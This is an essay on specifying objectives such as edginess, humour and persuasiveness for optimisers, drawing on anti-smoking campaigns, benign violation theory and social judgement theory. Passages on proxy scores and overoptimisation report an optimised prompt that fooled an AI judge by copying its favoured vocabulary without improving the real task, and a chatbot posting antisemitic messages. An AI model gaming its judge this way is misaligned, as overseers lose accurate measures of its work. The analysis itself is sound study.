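# Specifying Objectives Whose Best Examples Come Close to Transgression

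## What these objectives are and what it means to specify one

People ask comedians, advertisers, artists and now AI systems for work that is edgy, provocative, shocking or daring. Such work usually breaks a standard of decency, taste or law, or comes close to breaking one. A person or program that pursues one of these qualities as hard as possible also moves towards real offence, so much of the task is saying where to stop. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, this is a special case of the general problem of stating an objective that people recognise when they see it but struggle to write down.

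Suppose a health charity asks a designer, or an AI system that can produce a thousand drafts in a morning, for an anti-smoking poster that is "as provocative as possible". The charity will reject any draft that is too mild to be noticed or too provocative to display.

### The dull poster and the banned poster

Some evidence suggests that dull drafts fail. In *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed eight anti-smoking films to 125 pupils in Beijing and Kunming and asked which would be most and least effective at preventing smoking. The film that pupils most often chose as the least effective, with 38% picking it, showed a celebrity encouraging people not to smoke, and it made 13% uncomfortable. The three films most often chosen as the most effective dealt with emphysema, throat cancer and damaged organs,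 and each made roughly two thirds of the pupils uncomfortable. But discomfort did not guarantee a high rating. A film about what smoking does to a young woman's looks made 30% uncomfortable, and no pupil chose it as the most effective.

*The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) reports similar evidence from a much larger American survey, which followed about 16,000 pupils from 2000 to 2002, while two national campaigns were on air. The "truth" campaign showed risk-taking youths confronting the tobacco industry over its marketing. "Think. Don't Smoke", which the industry paid for, showed role models explaining why they had decided against cigarettes. Pupils who remembered seeing more of "truth" were less likely to take up smoking. Those who remembered more of "Think. Don't Smoke" were more likely to say they would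 smoke soon, though not more likely to start. These are correlations with what pupils recalled, and the campaigns differed in sponsor and message as well as in boldness, so the results cannot establish that tameness made "Think. Don't Smoke" less effective.

The other failure is to cross the line and have the work withdrawn. In 2007 the British Department of Health ran a £7 million campaign that showed smokers with fish hooks in their mouths. It drew 774 complaints, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the UK's advertising regulator, banned it, according to Marketing Week's *ASA bans DoH 'hooked' anti-smoking campaign*. Three years later a French association gave up a poster campaign that presented smoking as sexual submission, after family and feminist groups complained and the advertising standards body asked it to stop. Lichfield (2010), in *French ban 'oral sex' anti-smoking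 adverts posters*, reported that the association was pleased to have started a debate. A withdrawn poster may therefore still do some good, but it does not do the job of one that stays up.

### Norms, violations and the line

A *norm* is a shared standard of what is acceptable, whether moral, social, legal or aesthetic. A *violation* is a breach of a norm, as judged by some audience or rule-maker. *The line* is the point at which an output stops being acceptable to a given audience or under a given rule. A *transgressive quality*, such as edginess or shock, is one whose good examples break a norm or come close to breaking one.

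Specifying where the line is requires first specifying whose line it is. In the fish-hook case, the regulator thought the ads unlikely to cause adults serious offence or distress, but it objected to the posters because children could easily see them, according to its verdict in The Independent. The same picture was acceptable for adults but not for children, and an advertiser can't control who sees a poster on a street.

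Norm-breaking is *constitutive* of edginess and daring, meaning that it is part of what the words mean, so a poster nobody could object to is not edgy. It is only *correlated* with being funny, persuasive or engaging. It often turns up in good examples, but a pun for six-year-olds can be funny, and a woman describing her throat cancer can persuade, without breaking any norm. (Some theories of humour dispute this and hold that every joke requires a violation.) Shock is mostly like edginess in this respect. The Open University's course text *Shock* attributes the impact of shock advertising to messages that violate "social norms and expectations", though expectations are a little broader than norms.

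The distinction matters once an optimiser (any process that searches for higher-scoring outputs) is involved. If the charity scores its drafts for persuasiveness and discards every draft that violates a norm, it loses some good posters, but the search can still find clearer arguments and better photographs. If it scores them for provocativeness, the filter and the score depend on the same property, so each change that makes a draft safer also tends to lower its score. The risk of violating a norm is then part of the objective and can't be removed as a side effect, so somebody has to choose where the search should stop.

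Optimising for a quality that is only correlated with transgression can still lead to transgression. A search takes whatever route raises the score, and the transgressive route may be the easiest. Facebook, for example, found that posts drew more engagement the closer they came to what its rules prohibited. But the distinction does give the charity a reason to ask whether its objective should mention provocativeness at all. The charity wants fewer people to smoke, and provocativeness is its guess about how to achieve that. If the objective were to reduce smoking, the optimiser could find that a quiet poster works better.

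### Optimisers and their scores

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes three points at which an optimiser can act in an AI system. Training can change a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), a selection step can pick among finished outputs, and a human or automatic editor can keep rewriting the prompt. All three depend on a score and can exploit its mistakes.

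The score is nearly always a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the quality that people want. The charity cannot count the smokers it will deter before it prints anything, so it counts clicks or asks a panel. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses r\*(x, y) for the true value of an output y to a request x, and r̃(x, y) for the proxy. The proxy is misspecified when it fails to put outputs in the same order as r\*. Errors in the scores do harm only when they change that order, so a panel that marks every poster two points too high still picks the right winner. In one case that Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised a system's pass rate with an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system got no more precise at its job of identifying defects.

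A *reward model* is a model that learns from human ratings or comparisons to score outputs, and those scores then steer another model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual recipe. People see two outputs, A and B, and choose one. The reward model assigns each a number, r, and training adjusts the numbers to fit the choices under the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

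If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. If A scores two points more, it predicts about 88%. The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding a hundred to every score doesn't change them.

Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter, so no particular score means that a poster is unacceptably transgressive. The model learns where the line between acceptable and unacceptable falls only if its raters compared posters on both sides of it and consistently rejected those that had crossed. Even then, as Lambert points out, the chosen output is only better than the alternative. Raters comparing two posters that no council would allow on a bus shelter still choose one of them.

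A *judge model* does a similar job without special training on ratings. It is a general language model whose prompt gives the criteria for rating or comparing outputs. It takes little work to set up or change, since adding a criterion takes one more sentence in the prompt. However, the model's own biases also affect the score. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) lists sensitivity to length and to the order of the candidates among the recurring ones.

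The simplest way to use either kind of scorer is *best-of-n*, which means generating n candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the generator, only how often its rare outputs get through. Suppose one draft in a hundred crosses the line and a scorer for provocativeness ranks such drafts above the rest. The best of ten will then be unacceptable about 10% of the time, and the best of a hundred about 63% of the time, because the selected draft is unacceptable whenever at least one candidate is.

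### Three meanings of "specify"

A *specification* is whatever sets an optimiser's target. People who say edginess cannot be specified may mean any of three things, and they can be right about one and wrong about another.

One way to specify an objective is to write a formula or rule that settles every case without further judgment, such as "No more than eight words", which a short program can enforce. Many written rules look like this but still need someone to interpret them. The UK advertising code forbids causing fear or distress "without justifiable reason", requires that justified fear not be "excessive", and bans shocking images used "merely to attract attention". The rulings in the ASA's *Fear and distress* show how much judgment those words require. In 2023 the regulator accepted an animal-rights charity's picture of a dead cat, which it found possibly distasteful but not gruesome.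 The same year it ruled against a vegan charity's parody of a yoghurt advertisement, in which a smiling woman ate blood and offal. Both advertisers had a cause to promote, and the rule contains no measurement that separates the two cases, so someone had to look at the advertisements and decide.

A second way is to supply rated examples and let a scorer learn from them. Lambert says that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training language models against a reward model, emerged for "hard-to-specify problems", meaning those for which nobody can write a clear reward function. The method works partly because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than producing a good one. The charity's director may be unable to say what she wants and still choose consistently between posters, so a scorer can learn her preferences from her choices. The examples also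 reflect the blind spots of whoever rated them, and that person's view of where the line is.

The third way is to instruct a competent judge in words. Courts work like this, and one case concerned the "truth" campaign itself. The 1998 settlement that made the US tobacco companies pay for the campaign also forbade any "personal attack on, or vilification of" a person or company, but defined neither term. The foundation in charge nonetheless made its ads edgier than ordinary ones, to reach young people who challenge authority. In one, youths park an industrial shredder outside a tobacco company and offer, through megaphones, to destroy its embarrassing documents. The tobacco company Lorillard objected, and the dispute went to court in Delaware. The lower court worked out what "vilification" meant from how earlier legal writing had used the word. In 2006, the state's Supreme Court preferred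 dictionaries, and took the core meaning to be an unfounded denunciation that is also abusive or slanderous. The two courts also disagreed about whether the ads referred to any particular company, but both cleared every ad.

Two judges with different methods reached the same verdicts from an undefined phrase, which is some evidence that instructions in words can work. But Lorillard read the same phrase as covering anything that would "disparage, depreciate or lower the standing of" a tobacco company, and on that reading hardly any of the campaign could have run. The instruction settled what was allowed only in combination with a judge whose reading the parties had to accept. A judge model's verdict likewise depends on how it interprets its rubric as well as on what the rubric contains, as Wahi notes.

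One of the three can work where another fails. If a celebrity dies of lung cancer on Monday, a joke about him that was fine last week may be unacceptable on Tuesday. A competent judge can be told this in one sentence, but a reward model needs new ratings. The director's taste is the opposite case, because it is clear from her choices but she can't capture it in a sentence. A specification that works for a human designer with three drafts may still fail for an optimiser with a thousand, because the optimiser will reach drafts that nobody considered when writing the rule, rating the examples or wording the instruction.

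### Two claims to test

Much of the worry about these objectives rests on the claim that the best examples lie near the line. For constitutive qualities, this is partly true by definition, since an edgier poster is one that comes closer to breaking a norm or goes further in breaking it. Whether audiences also think such a poster is *better* is an empirical question. Their approval might peak just short of the line, well before it, or, for some art, beyond it. The posters and films discussed so far do not settle this question. Pupils found the cancer films uncomfortable, but showing illness on screen need not violate a norm. The "truth" ads were edgy by design, yet the Delaware Supreme Court found their tone usually "friendly or helpful" and did not treat them as a close case.

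Even if the best examples lie close to the line, optimising for the quality won't necessarily carry outputs over it. If the score fell steeply at exactly the right place, even a strong optimiser would stop there. The danger is *overoptimisation*, which means pushing a proxy so far that the real quality stops improving or falls. This depends on how well the scorer captures the line and how strongly the search optimises the score. Cases such as the antisemitic messages that xAI's chatbot Grok posted in July 2025, under instructions not to be afraid of offending people, are alarming, but a single case cannot separate the effect of the objective from everything else about the system. Isolating that effect requires holding the scorer fixed, increasing the optimisation, and tracking both violations and scores.

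## Humour: violations that also seem harmless

According to some theories of humour, every joke breaks a norm. If they are right, humour belongs with edginess and daring, and a filter that removed every violation would also remove every joke. In one of these theories, *benign violation theory*, people find something funny when they judge it to be both a violation and benign at the same time. Hatzithomas (2024) criticises the theory and offers a rival account in *Play-mirth theory*, but still ranks it as one of the two modern theories with the best empirical support.

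### Wrong and all right at once

The linguist Thomas Veatch set out the idea in *A Theory of Humor* (1998). On his account, an amused person sees a situation as both normal and a breach of their "subjective moral order", the principles they believe in and care about. Someone who sees only the normal side has nothing to laugh at. People take offence when they see only the breach, or when they care so much about the principle that the breach crowds out any sense that things are normal. A joke can therefore amuse one person and offend another, even if both understand it equally well.

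McGraw and Warren (2010), in *Benign Violations*, turned this into a hypothesis to test in the laboratory. They replaced "normal" with "benign", so the second judgement became a *benign appraisal*, the judgement that a violation is still acceptable or harmless. They also made the strong claim that something is funny if and only if it meets all the conditions.

Violations in this sense include not only immoral acts but also physical threats, insults, odd behaviour, misused words and anything else that clashes with a person's sense of how the world ought to be. The standard example is tickling, a mock attack. The laughter ends if the attack becomes too rough or stops. On this view, people can't tickle themselves because their own fingers pose no threat. Jokes can fail in the same two ways. The Humor Research Lab's *Benign Violation Theory*, a short statement from McGraw's group, calls these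 failures "too tame" and "too risqué", which are also the charity's two reasons for rejecting a poster.

### The first experiments

McGraw and Warren tested the theory on moral violations because psychologists had mostly linked these with disgust, not amusement. In the first study, 66 people on a university campus read four short scenarios, each in two versions. In one scenario, a dying man tells his son to do whatever he wishes with his remains, and the son either buries the ashes (the control) or snorts them (the violation). Averaged over the four scenarios, 44% of participants said the violation made them laugh, against 5% for the control. Participants judged the behaviour wrong in 69% of cases for the violation and 2% for the control. In 27% of cases, the same person judged the behaviour wrong and said it made them laugh.

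The control versions were plain sentences without jokes, so the comparison shows only that a violation can add humour to a dull story. The next study tested the claim about simultaneous judgements. Each of 73 people read one version of the ashes story while an assistant, who did not know which version it was, watched for smiles and laughter. The readers then said whether they could interpret the behaviour as wrong, and whether they could interpret it as not wrong. Among those who answered yes to both, 44% had shown amusement, against 13% of the rest. The difference is large, but a theory that calls the double judgement necessary does not easily explain the 13%. The readers also judged the behaviour after reacting to the story, so those who had just laughed may have been readier to call it acceptable.

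Three more experiments tested what makes a violation seem benign. McGraw and Warren proposed three routes:

- A second norm permits what the first forbids. A man uses his kitten for sexual pleasure, and the kitten either purrs or whines. If it purrs, the act still breaks a sexual norm but passes a norm against causing harm.
- The audience is only weakly committed to the norm. A church raffles off a Hummer, a large SUV, to recruit members. People who never go to church have less invested in its sanctity.
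- The violation feels *psychologically distant*, meaning far away in space or time, about strangers, or hypothetical. Before reading about a man who has sex with a dead chicken and then eats it, students plotted two points on a graph, either far apart or close together. The exercise was meant to put them in a distant or a close frame of mind.

| Route to "benign" | Readers of the violation | Amused, more benign condition | Amused, less benign condition | Disgusted, in the same order |
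|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second norm (kitten purrs or whines) | 36 | 61% | 28% | 94% and 94% |
| Weak commitment (non-churchgoers or churchgoers) | 39 | 92% | 62% | 69% and 65% |
| Distance (points far apart or close) | 40 | 73% | 39% | 86% and 83% |

In all three experiments, amusement changed a good deal while disgust hardly changed. Most of the readers who were amused by the kitten and chicken stories were also disgusted by them. A filter that rejected whatever disgusts people would have rejected both the funnier and the less funny version, so a measure of disgust can't replace a measure of whether people see a violation as harmless.

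The samples were very small, however. The kitten result compares 11 amused people out of 18 with 5 out of 18, and the church result rests on 13 non-churchgoers, who may have differed from churchgoers in many other ways. The graph-plotting exercise has a worse problem, which concerns the earlier research it came from. That research reported that plotting distant points made people feel less close to their families. Pashler, Coburn and Harris (2012), in *Priming of Social Distance?*, repeated it with the same coordinates and an experimenter who did not know who had plotted which points. They found no sign of the effect on feelings of closeness among 92 students, or on calorie estimates for food among another 92. They did not test humour, but their results remove the main reason to believe that the exercise creates a feeling of distance.

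### Distance can rescue a joke or spoil it

*Too Close for Comfort, or Too Far to Care?* (McGraw, Warren and colleagues, 2012) provides better evidence about distance. Benign violation theory predicts that distance, by reducing threat, makes a severe violation funnier because it then seems benign, but makes a mild one less funny because it removes the little threat there was. The old saying that comedy is tragedy plus time implies instead that distance always helps.

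In the simplest of their five studies, 99% of 87 students said being hit by a car would be funnier if it had happened five years ago rather than yesterday. For a stubbed toe, only 18% chose the older accident.

Another study used a young woman's online posts, in which she discovers that her text messages to a relief fund have been costing her money. When the bill was $1,880, readers found it funnier if they imagined her as a stranger (2.65 on a scale from 0 to 5) than as a friend (2.18). When it was $50, the order reversed (2.00 for a stranger and 2.69 for a friend). The researchers acknowledged that participants in both of these studies could easily tell that near and distant events were being compared, so they disguised the comparison in the next study. It used two photographs, one of a man whose finger seems to poke out through his eye socket and one of a man with a frozen beard. Students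 who believed the pictures were fake found the finger somewhat funnier, and the beard less funny, than students who believed they were real. A version with 350 adults, which made the pictures look near or far on the page, found the same pattern.

The crossing is the important result, and it was statistically reliable in each of these experiments. Its two halves were weaker when tested separately, and in both photograph studies the difference for the finger picture could have been due to chance. McGraw and colleagues also concede that their data fit an older idea, that humour peaks at a moderate level of arousal, though they say other experiments have led most humour researchers to drop it.

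In *The Rise and Fall of Humor*, McGraw, Williams and Warren (2014) collected reactions over about 100 days to jokes about Hurricane Sandy, which struck the United States in October 2012. The same jokes became funnier and then less funny. So a joke about a dead celebrity may be unacceptable at first, good a month later and pointless after a year. Anyone who stores ratings of topical jokes needs to store the date as well, and can't assume that jokes only become safer to use over time.

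### Later tests

*What makes things funny?*, Westwood's student project at the University of Cape Town, repeated the first experiment with 204 students. Westwood made small changes to the scenarios and asked whether the behaviour was amusing, reasoning that people laugh for many reasons and often don't laugh when they read alone. The basic result held in this larger sample from another country, with an average of 42% finding the violation versions amusing, against 13% for the controls.

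Earleywine and Mankoff, in *Are Benign Violations Necessary for Humor?*, gave the violation versions to 487 American students, who rated each from 0 to 3 for how funny, how wrong and how "not wrong" it was. In all four scenarios, students who rated the story as at least somewhat "wrong" and at least somewhat "not wrong" found it funnier than the other students did. The gap was widest for the ashes scenario, which the first group rated 0.95 for funniness and the others rated 0.30. This is good evidence for the double judgement, because everyone read the same words and only their interpretations differed.

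The theory's proponents have also compared it with its main competitor, the theory that humour comes from incongruity, or a mismatch with what people expect. *Differentiating what is humorous from what is not* (Warren and McgGraw, 2016) reported six studies in which benign violation separated funny from unfunny experiences better than the usual definitions of incongruity did. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2016), the studies had over 1,200 participants, mostly undergraduates. Incongruity has trouble explaining why tragedies, which are often surprising, aren't funny, and why people enjoy pleasant surprises without laughing. In a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Warren, Barsky and McGraw say that their 2021 review of hundreds of studies led them to the same account of humour. These findings all come from the theory's proponents, though, and independent tests have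 given less support to the claim that a benign violation is necessary.

### Is the funniest joke the one nearest the line?

According to benign violation theory, funny things fall between two limits, and the funniest could be anywhere between them. The theory is easily confused with the stronger claim that a joke keeps getting funnier right up to the point where it becomes unacceptable.

Three groups of students have rated the same four scenarios, with some differences in detail, and their answers do not support the stronger claim.

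| Scenario | McGraw and Warren: wrong / laughed | Westwood: wrong / amused | Earleywine and Mankoff: wrong / funny (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pork company hires a rabbi to advertise its products | 21% / 62% | 68% / 72% | 1.21 / 1.13 |
| A daughter sells her virginity online to pay family debts | 78% / 45% | 89% / 10% | 2.17 / 0.65 |
| A son snorts his father's ashes | 82% / 38% | 87% / 43% | 2.41 / 0.45 |
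| The bride's mother pockets the staff's tips | 94% / 32% | 90% / 42% | 2.14 / 0.39 |

In every group, the scenario that seemed least wrong was the funniest. Similarly, participants found the photograph of the frozen beard funnier than the one of the finger through the eye at every distance. Even the beard's lowest average in the student experiment (2.22 out of 5) was well above the finger's highest (1.50). A tame joke can also be as funny as an immoral one. *Does a stronger moral identity lead to a more reserved sense of humor?* (2024) had 39 graduate students rate ten jokes that involved moral violations and ten that did not. The two sets averaged 3.89 and 3.90 out of 7 for funniness. The near-perfect tie may partly reflect how the researchers chose the jokes, since the experiment needed sets suitable for comparison.

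Each person could still find jokes funniest near the line. The scenarios differ in more than severity, and the rabbi may be a better joke. An average also mixes people who find a story just acceptable with people who find it far too much, and the second group lowers the score. Some evidence also points the other way, including a 1983 paper, cited by McGraw and Warren, whose title reports that more aggressive cartoons are funnier. But a writer who has to amuse a broad audience with one text is working with something like the average, where the milder violation has done better.

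Studies of pleasures related to humour find that enjoyment peaks at different degrees of deviation. Warren and Campbell (2014), in *What Makes Things Cool?*, found that departing from a norm made people and brands seem cooler only when the departure seemed appropriate. It helped if the norm seemed unnecessary or illegitimate, and if the departure was bounded (small or occasional rather than extreme or constant). Coolness is the closest parallel to humour because it also involves norms, and the finding favours moderate deviation over going as far as possible.

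The evidence on chilli comes closest to supporting the stronger claim. In *Glad to Be Sad, and Other Examples of Benign Masochism*, Rozin and colleagues (2013) examined 29 experiences that are unpleasant at first but that many people come to enjoy, including sad music and burning food. They use *benign masochism* to mean the pleasure of feeling a threat that one knows to be false. Many chilli eaters most enjoy the burn just below the point where it becomes unbearable. Fear seems to work differently. In *Playing With Fear*, Andersen and colleagues (2020) fitted heart-rate monitors to 110 visitors to a haunted house and asked them about the experience. Enjoyment was highest at intermediate levels of fear.

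Even the chilli result applies poorly to jokes, because a comedian has to guess a whole audience's limits before speaking. An eater's limit is set by their own pain, and nobody else has to accept it. Eaters can also find their limit safely by adding sauce a little at a time, and they know at once when they have gone too far.

### What counts as a violation?

Critics worry that "violation" can be interpreted to fit anything that makes people laugh, and the church experiment gives them an example. In its control version, a credit union raffled the same Hummer. This should have amused almost nobody, but it amused 56% of readers. The church version amused 72%, a difference that could easily be chance in a group of 80. McGraw and Warren suspected that readers knew the brand name as slang for a sexual act, which would make the control an unintended benign violation. They may have been right, but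 they did not check. If researchers look for a hidden violation every time people laugh unexpectedly, no result can count against the theory.

Westwood's statistics have the same problem. To get a finer measure than yes or no, she gave two points when a student found a story both wrong and amusing, and one point when the student found it amusing but not wrong, reasoning that the amused student had probably noticed that society disapproves. This scoring assumes part of what the experiment was supposed to test, so the stronger effect she obtained with it adds little support.

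In *A Theory of Humor*, Veatch anticipates the charge of circularity and replies that researchers can sometimes check how attached a person is to a principle without asking what makes that person laugh. Churchgoing, for example, is a crude check. It lets researchers predict who will laugh before anyone hears the joke, which is the right kind of defence. The defence works less well for puns, because few people belong to an institution that would show how much they care about the correct use of words.

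Puns are the hardest case for the theory. In one of the jokes that Earleywine and Mankoff added, an atom says it has lost an electron and, when another atom asks if it's sure, replies that it's positive. This was the funniest of their eight items, and 461 of the 487 students rated it not wrong at all. Those 461 gave it an average funniness rating of 1.51, against 0.64 for the four moral scenarios. Two other jokes were also rated funnier than the scenarios by students who saw nothing wrong in them, and a fourth was not. The comparison favours the new items because they are polished jokes, while the scenarios are bare descriptions. Still, if humour requires a violation, the atom joke must contain one, and those 461 students reported none.

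The usual reply is that a pun breaks a rule of language under one reading and obeys it under another. The students may also have taken "wrong" to mean immoral, especially since the joke appeared alongside sordid stories about ashes and stolen tips. Of the 487 students, 123 denied that the atom joke was "not wrong" to any degree, and at least 97 of those 123 must have rated it neither wrong nor "not wrong". The question probably made no sense to them when applied to a pun.

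This defence raises a problem about how to define a violation. If a violation is whatever people will call wrong when asked, researchers can measure it, but some jokes work without one. If it is any departure from the ordinary use of words, puns qualify, but so do slips of the tongue and spelling mistakes, and everyday conversation should be very funny, an objection Hatzithomas reports from earlier critics. The narrow definition is more useful for specifying humour, and under it norm-breaking is correlated with being funny but does not define it.

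### Benign violations that nobody laughs at

The spelling mistakes point to another weakness in the theory, that its conditions may not be sufficient for humour. A driver who stays two minutes over a parking limit has broken a rule harmlessly, but nobody laughs. Hatzithomas adds cases of benign masochism, where people can enjoy a false threat without finding it funny.

Hatzithomas also measured how well the theory separates good jokes from bad ones. He asked 104 Greek students to recall a joke that had worked on them and one that had failed, and to rate what caused each reaction. They saw the joke as "both wrong and not wrong" in 43% of the successes and 5% of the failures. Most of the jokes that met this condition had therefore succeeded (45 of about 50), but more than half of the successful jokes did not meet it (59 of 104).

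His own theory did far better. It requires a *playful turn*, a sudden shift from a more serious view of something to a less serious one, and the turn must be consistent with what the listener wants. The combination appeared in 96% of the successes and 1% of the failures. But nearly all of that accuracy came from the condition about the listener's wants, and asking people whether a joke was consistent with what they wanted is close to asking whether they liked it. A measure that close to the result it should predict is of little use to a specifier. The students were also recalling clear hits and flops, which are easier to tell apart than two drafts of one joke.

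Defenders can retreat to the weaker claim, already made in New Hampshire Public Radio's account, that the conditions are "typically sufficient". That is believable and still allows predictions about groups of people, but it means the theory can't be used to rank jokes. A brilliant draft and a feeble one may both be benign violations, and the theory can't explain the difference because it doesn't account for timing, surprise or wording.

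### Benign to whom?

Kant and Norman (2019), in *You Must Be Joking!*, argue that researchers have mostly studied whether one person finds one thing funny and have neglected the relation between a joke's teller and its listener. Each has a "sweet spot", a range within which a violation seems benign, and the two ranges may overlap only in part or not at all. When a joke falls within the teller's range but outside the listener's, the listener finds it either offensive or not worth laughing at.

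Power is one reason for the mismatch. Research on social distance suggests that powerful people feel further from their subordinates than their subordinates feel from them. A manager may therefore feel comfortably distant from a joke that strikes a junior colleague as close and threatening, and may also be worse at noticing the colleague's reaction. A joke that feels daring to the junior colleague may seem bland to the manager. Kant and Norman's paper has no new data, but some of the studies it cites fit this explanation. Survey respondents said they would be more likely to regard sexual and sexist jokes as harassment if they came from a manager than from a co-worker. In an experiment, people primed to feel powerful rated jokes as less offensive and less funny, which would make sense if they had missed the violation.

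This is more a warning about how people apply the theory than a refutation of it. Veatch had already treated the violation as relative to the person who perceives it. Kant and Norman add that the person who decides whether a joke is harmless is often the one with the least reason to feel threatened by it. If a company's senior staff rate the jokes for its advertising, they may sincerely find them harmless, but their ratings may tell the company little about whether the public will agree.

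Culture and setting also matter. Kant and Norman describe research in which people interpreted sexist jokes differently in a comedy club, where such jokes were tolerated, than in a workplace, where they were not. The table of scenarios shows that audiences can differ widely over almost the same words. In the first experiment, 21% of the American students thought it wrong for a rabbi to advertise pork, compared with 68% of the students in Cape Town. The story about selling one's virginity made 45% of the Americans laugh but amused 10% of the South Africans. The questions were not identical, so the exact gaps mean little, but no score based on the text alone could have been right for both groups.

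Someone who wants to specify humour can take two questions from this research: does a person see something wrong in the joke, and does the same person also see it as all right? Each person's two answers have to be kept together. Suppose half of an audience finds a joke simply wrong and the other half finds it simply harmless. On the theory, nobody laughs. In another audience, half the people find the joke both wrong and all right, and the other half find it neither. The first half may laugh. In both audiences, half the people answered "wrong" and half answered "all right", so ratings averaged separately for each question can't distinguish them.

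## Persuasion: how far a message can go

An attempt to persuade, like a joke, can fail by being too tame or too offensive. A message that repeats what listeners already believe gives them nothing to change, and one that strays too far from their beliefs or their idea of decent behaviour gives them a reason to stop listening. A persuader can also go too far by making things up, which hardly matters in jokes. Listeners tend to react against extreme demands and offensive tactics, but recent experiments with AI persuaders suggest that listeners mostly fail to notice false claims.

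### How far from the listener's own view

*Social judgement theory*, which the psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland set out in 1961, describes a person's opinion as three ranges of views rather than a single point on a scale. The *latitude of acceptance* surrounds the person's preferred position and contains the views they find reasonable. The *latitude of rejection* contains the views they find unreasonable or objectionable, and the *latitude of noncommitment* contains those they find neither reasonable nor objectionable. A smoker might accept that cigarettes cost too much, have no opinion about plain packaging, and reject a ban on sales. A First Look, the companion site to a communication textbook, recommends that persuaders find out where a listener's three ranges lie and how wide they are.

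The theory predicts that a message changes minds more the further it is from the listener's view, up to a limit. Summaries disagree about where that limit is. McGraw Hill's *Theory Abstracts* puts it at the edge of what the listener accepts, and First Look's *Social Judgment Theory* puts it where rejection begins. The views the listener feels neutral about lie between those two points, so the gap is large for someone with few firm opinions. A message in the latitude of rejection may *boomerang*, pushing the listener the other way. People who are deeply involved in an issue usually reject a wide range of views, so a persuader can most easily go too far with them.

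In 1957 Hovland, Sherif and O. J. Harvey studied opinions about prohibition in Oklahoma. They found that, broadly, messages moderately distant from people's views changed those views more than very close or very distant ones did.

Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko showed in 1966 that the best distance also depends on who is speaking. Their students read an essay arguing that people need only a certain amount of sleep a night, ranging from eight hours to none. Some students believed the writer was a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist, and others believed he was a YMCA director. The YMCA director was most persuasive when he recommended about three hours. The physiologist became more persuasive as his recommendation fell to one hour, and less persuasive only when he claimed that people need no sleep at all.

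One hour was therefore the most persuasive number to recommend when the essay was attributed to the physiologist, but a poor choice when the same essay was attributed to the YMCA director. A scorer given only the text can't account for the source. Sleep also suits such an experiment unusually well, because few students care deeply about the answer and the distance between two positions can be measured in hours. There is no comparable unit for how provocative a poster is.

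The theory seems to imply that the most persuasive message lies right beside the line. For one listener with a sharp limit, it does. An audience is different, because its members have different limits. Suppose that a message at distance d moves everyone who tolerates it by an amount proportional to d, and has no effect on anyone else. If the listeners' limits are spread evenly between 0 and D, a fraction 1 − d/D of them will tolerate the message, and the average movement is proportional to

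d(1 − d/D).

The audience's average shift toward the message is largest when d is half of D, where half the audience rejects the message. If those who reject it move away by as much as the others move closer, the average shift becomes proportional to d(1 − 2d/D). The best distance then drops to a quarter of D, and a quarter of the audience rejects the message.

The assumptions are crude, but they show that the best message for a crowd can be far inside the limits of its most tolerant members and far outside those of its least tolerant. An optimiser that maximises average movement will choose that message even if it loses a large minority. If the charity minds alienating a quarter of the public, it has to specify that separately, because the average doesn't show how many people were alienated.

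It would help to know people's limits before testing any message on them. In *Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action*, Sherif and colleagues (1973) looked for ways to infer how involved people are in an issue from how they do tasks that never ask how much it matters to them. Like churchgoing in the humour experiments, such a measure could predict who will reject a message.

### Bold wording

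Two messages can ask for the same thing but differ in how strongly they put it. *Language expectancy theory*, which the communication researcher Michael Burgoon developed with colleagues, deals with this difference. Social norms lead listeners to expect a certain style from a certain kind of speaker. Breaking those expectations makes a speaker more persuasive if listeners like the departure, and less persuasive if it seems inappropriate. Someone with a bad reputation can also gain by being more reasonable than the audience feared.

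AURA Lab's *Language expectancy theory* describes studies in which women who used very intense language were often less persuasive, because it clashed with what people then expected of women. Those expectations have since shifted, so the results may not hold today. Ratings of slogans would also go out of date, as the ratings of jokes about Hurricane Sandy did, though more slowly.

AURA Lab also notes that the theory doesn't precisely predict where a welcome violation turns into an unwelcome one, which is the number the charity needs. Without it, designers can use the theory to explain afterwards why a bold slogan succeeded or failed, but not to decide how bold to be.

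Research on health campaigns gives firmer guidance about orders, which are one kind of strong wording. Psychologists use the term *reactance* for the urge to resist when a message seems to take away one's freedom to choose. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, pooled 35 studies of reactance with 10,658 participants. Forceful language made people feel that their freedom was under threat, which led to resistance and made persuasion less likely (Petrova, 2026, *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*). A poster that shocks nobody and breaks no taboo could still go too far by telling smokers what they must do.

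### Attention without support

Advertisers who shock people on purpose hope that the attention they gain will outweigh the offence they give. In *Does It Pay to Shock?*, Dahl, Frankenberger and Manchanda (2003) tested this in two laboratory studies that compared shocking advertisements about preventing HIV with ones that used fear or plain information. The shocking content drew more attention from the university students, helped them remember the advertisement and had a good effect on their behaviour. The Open University attributes the effect on memory to the effort of working out why anyone would send such a message.

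The comparison with fear is the most useful part of the research for the charity. According to Skyword, a marketing company that summarised it, the shocking HIV-prevention advertisement used swearing and partial nudity, while the frightening one warned of a shorter life and broke no social norm. If the summary is right, breaking a norm got the advertisement noticed, but both advertisements changed behaviour by the same amount.

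Work on charity advertising also casts doubt on shock as a target. In *Shocking People Into Action*, Cockrill and Parsonage found that surprise, compassion and interest influenced what people intended to do, while shock was largely ineffective. They conclude that shock advertising can work, but not because it shocks people. A charity that scored its drafts by how shocked a panel felt would be maximising an emotion that has little effect on the outcome it wants.

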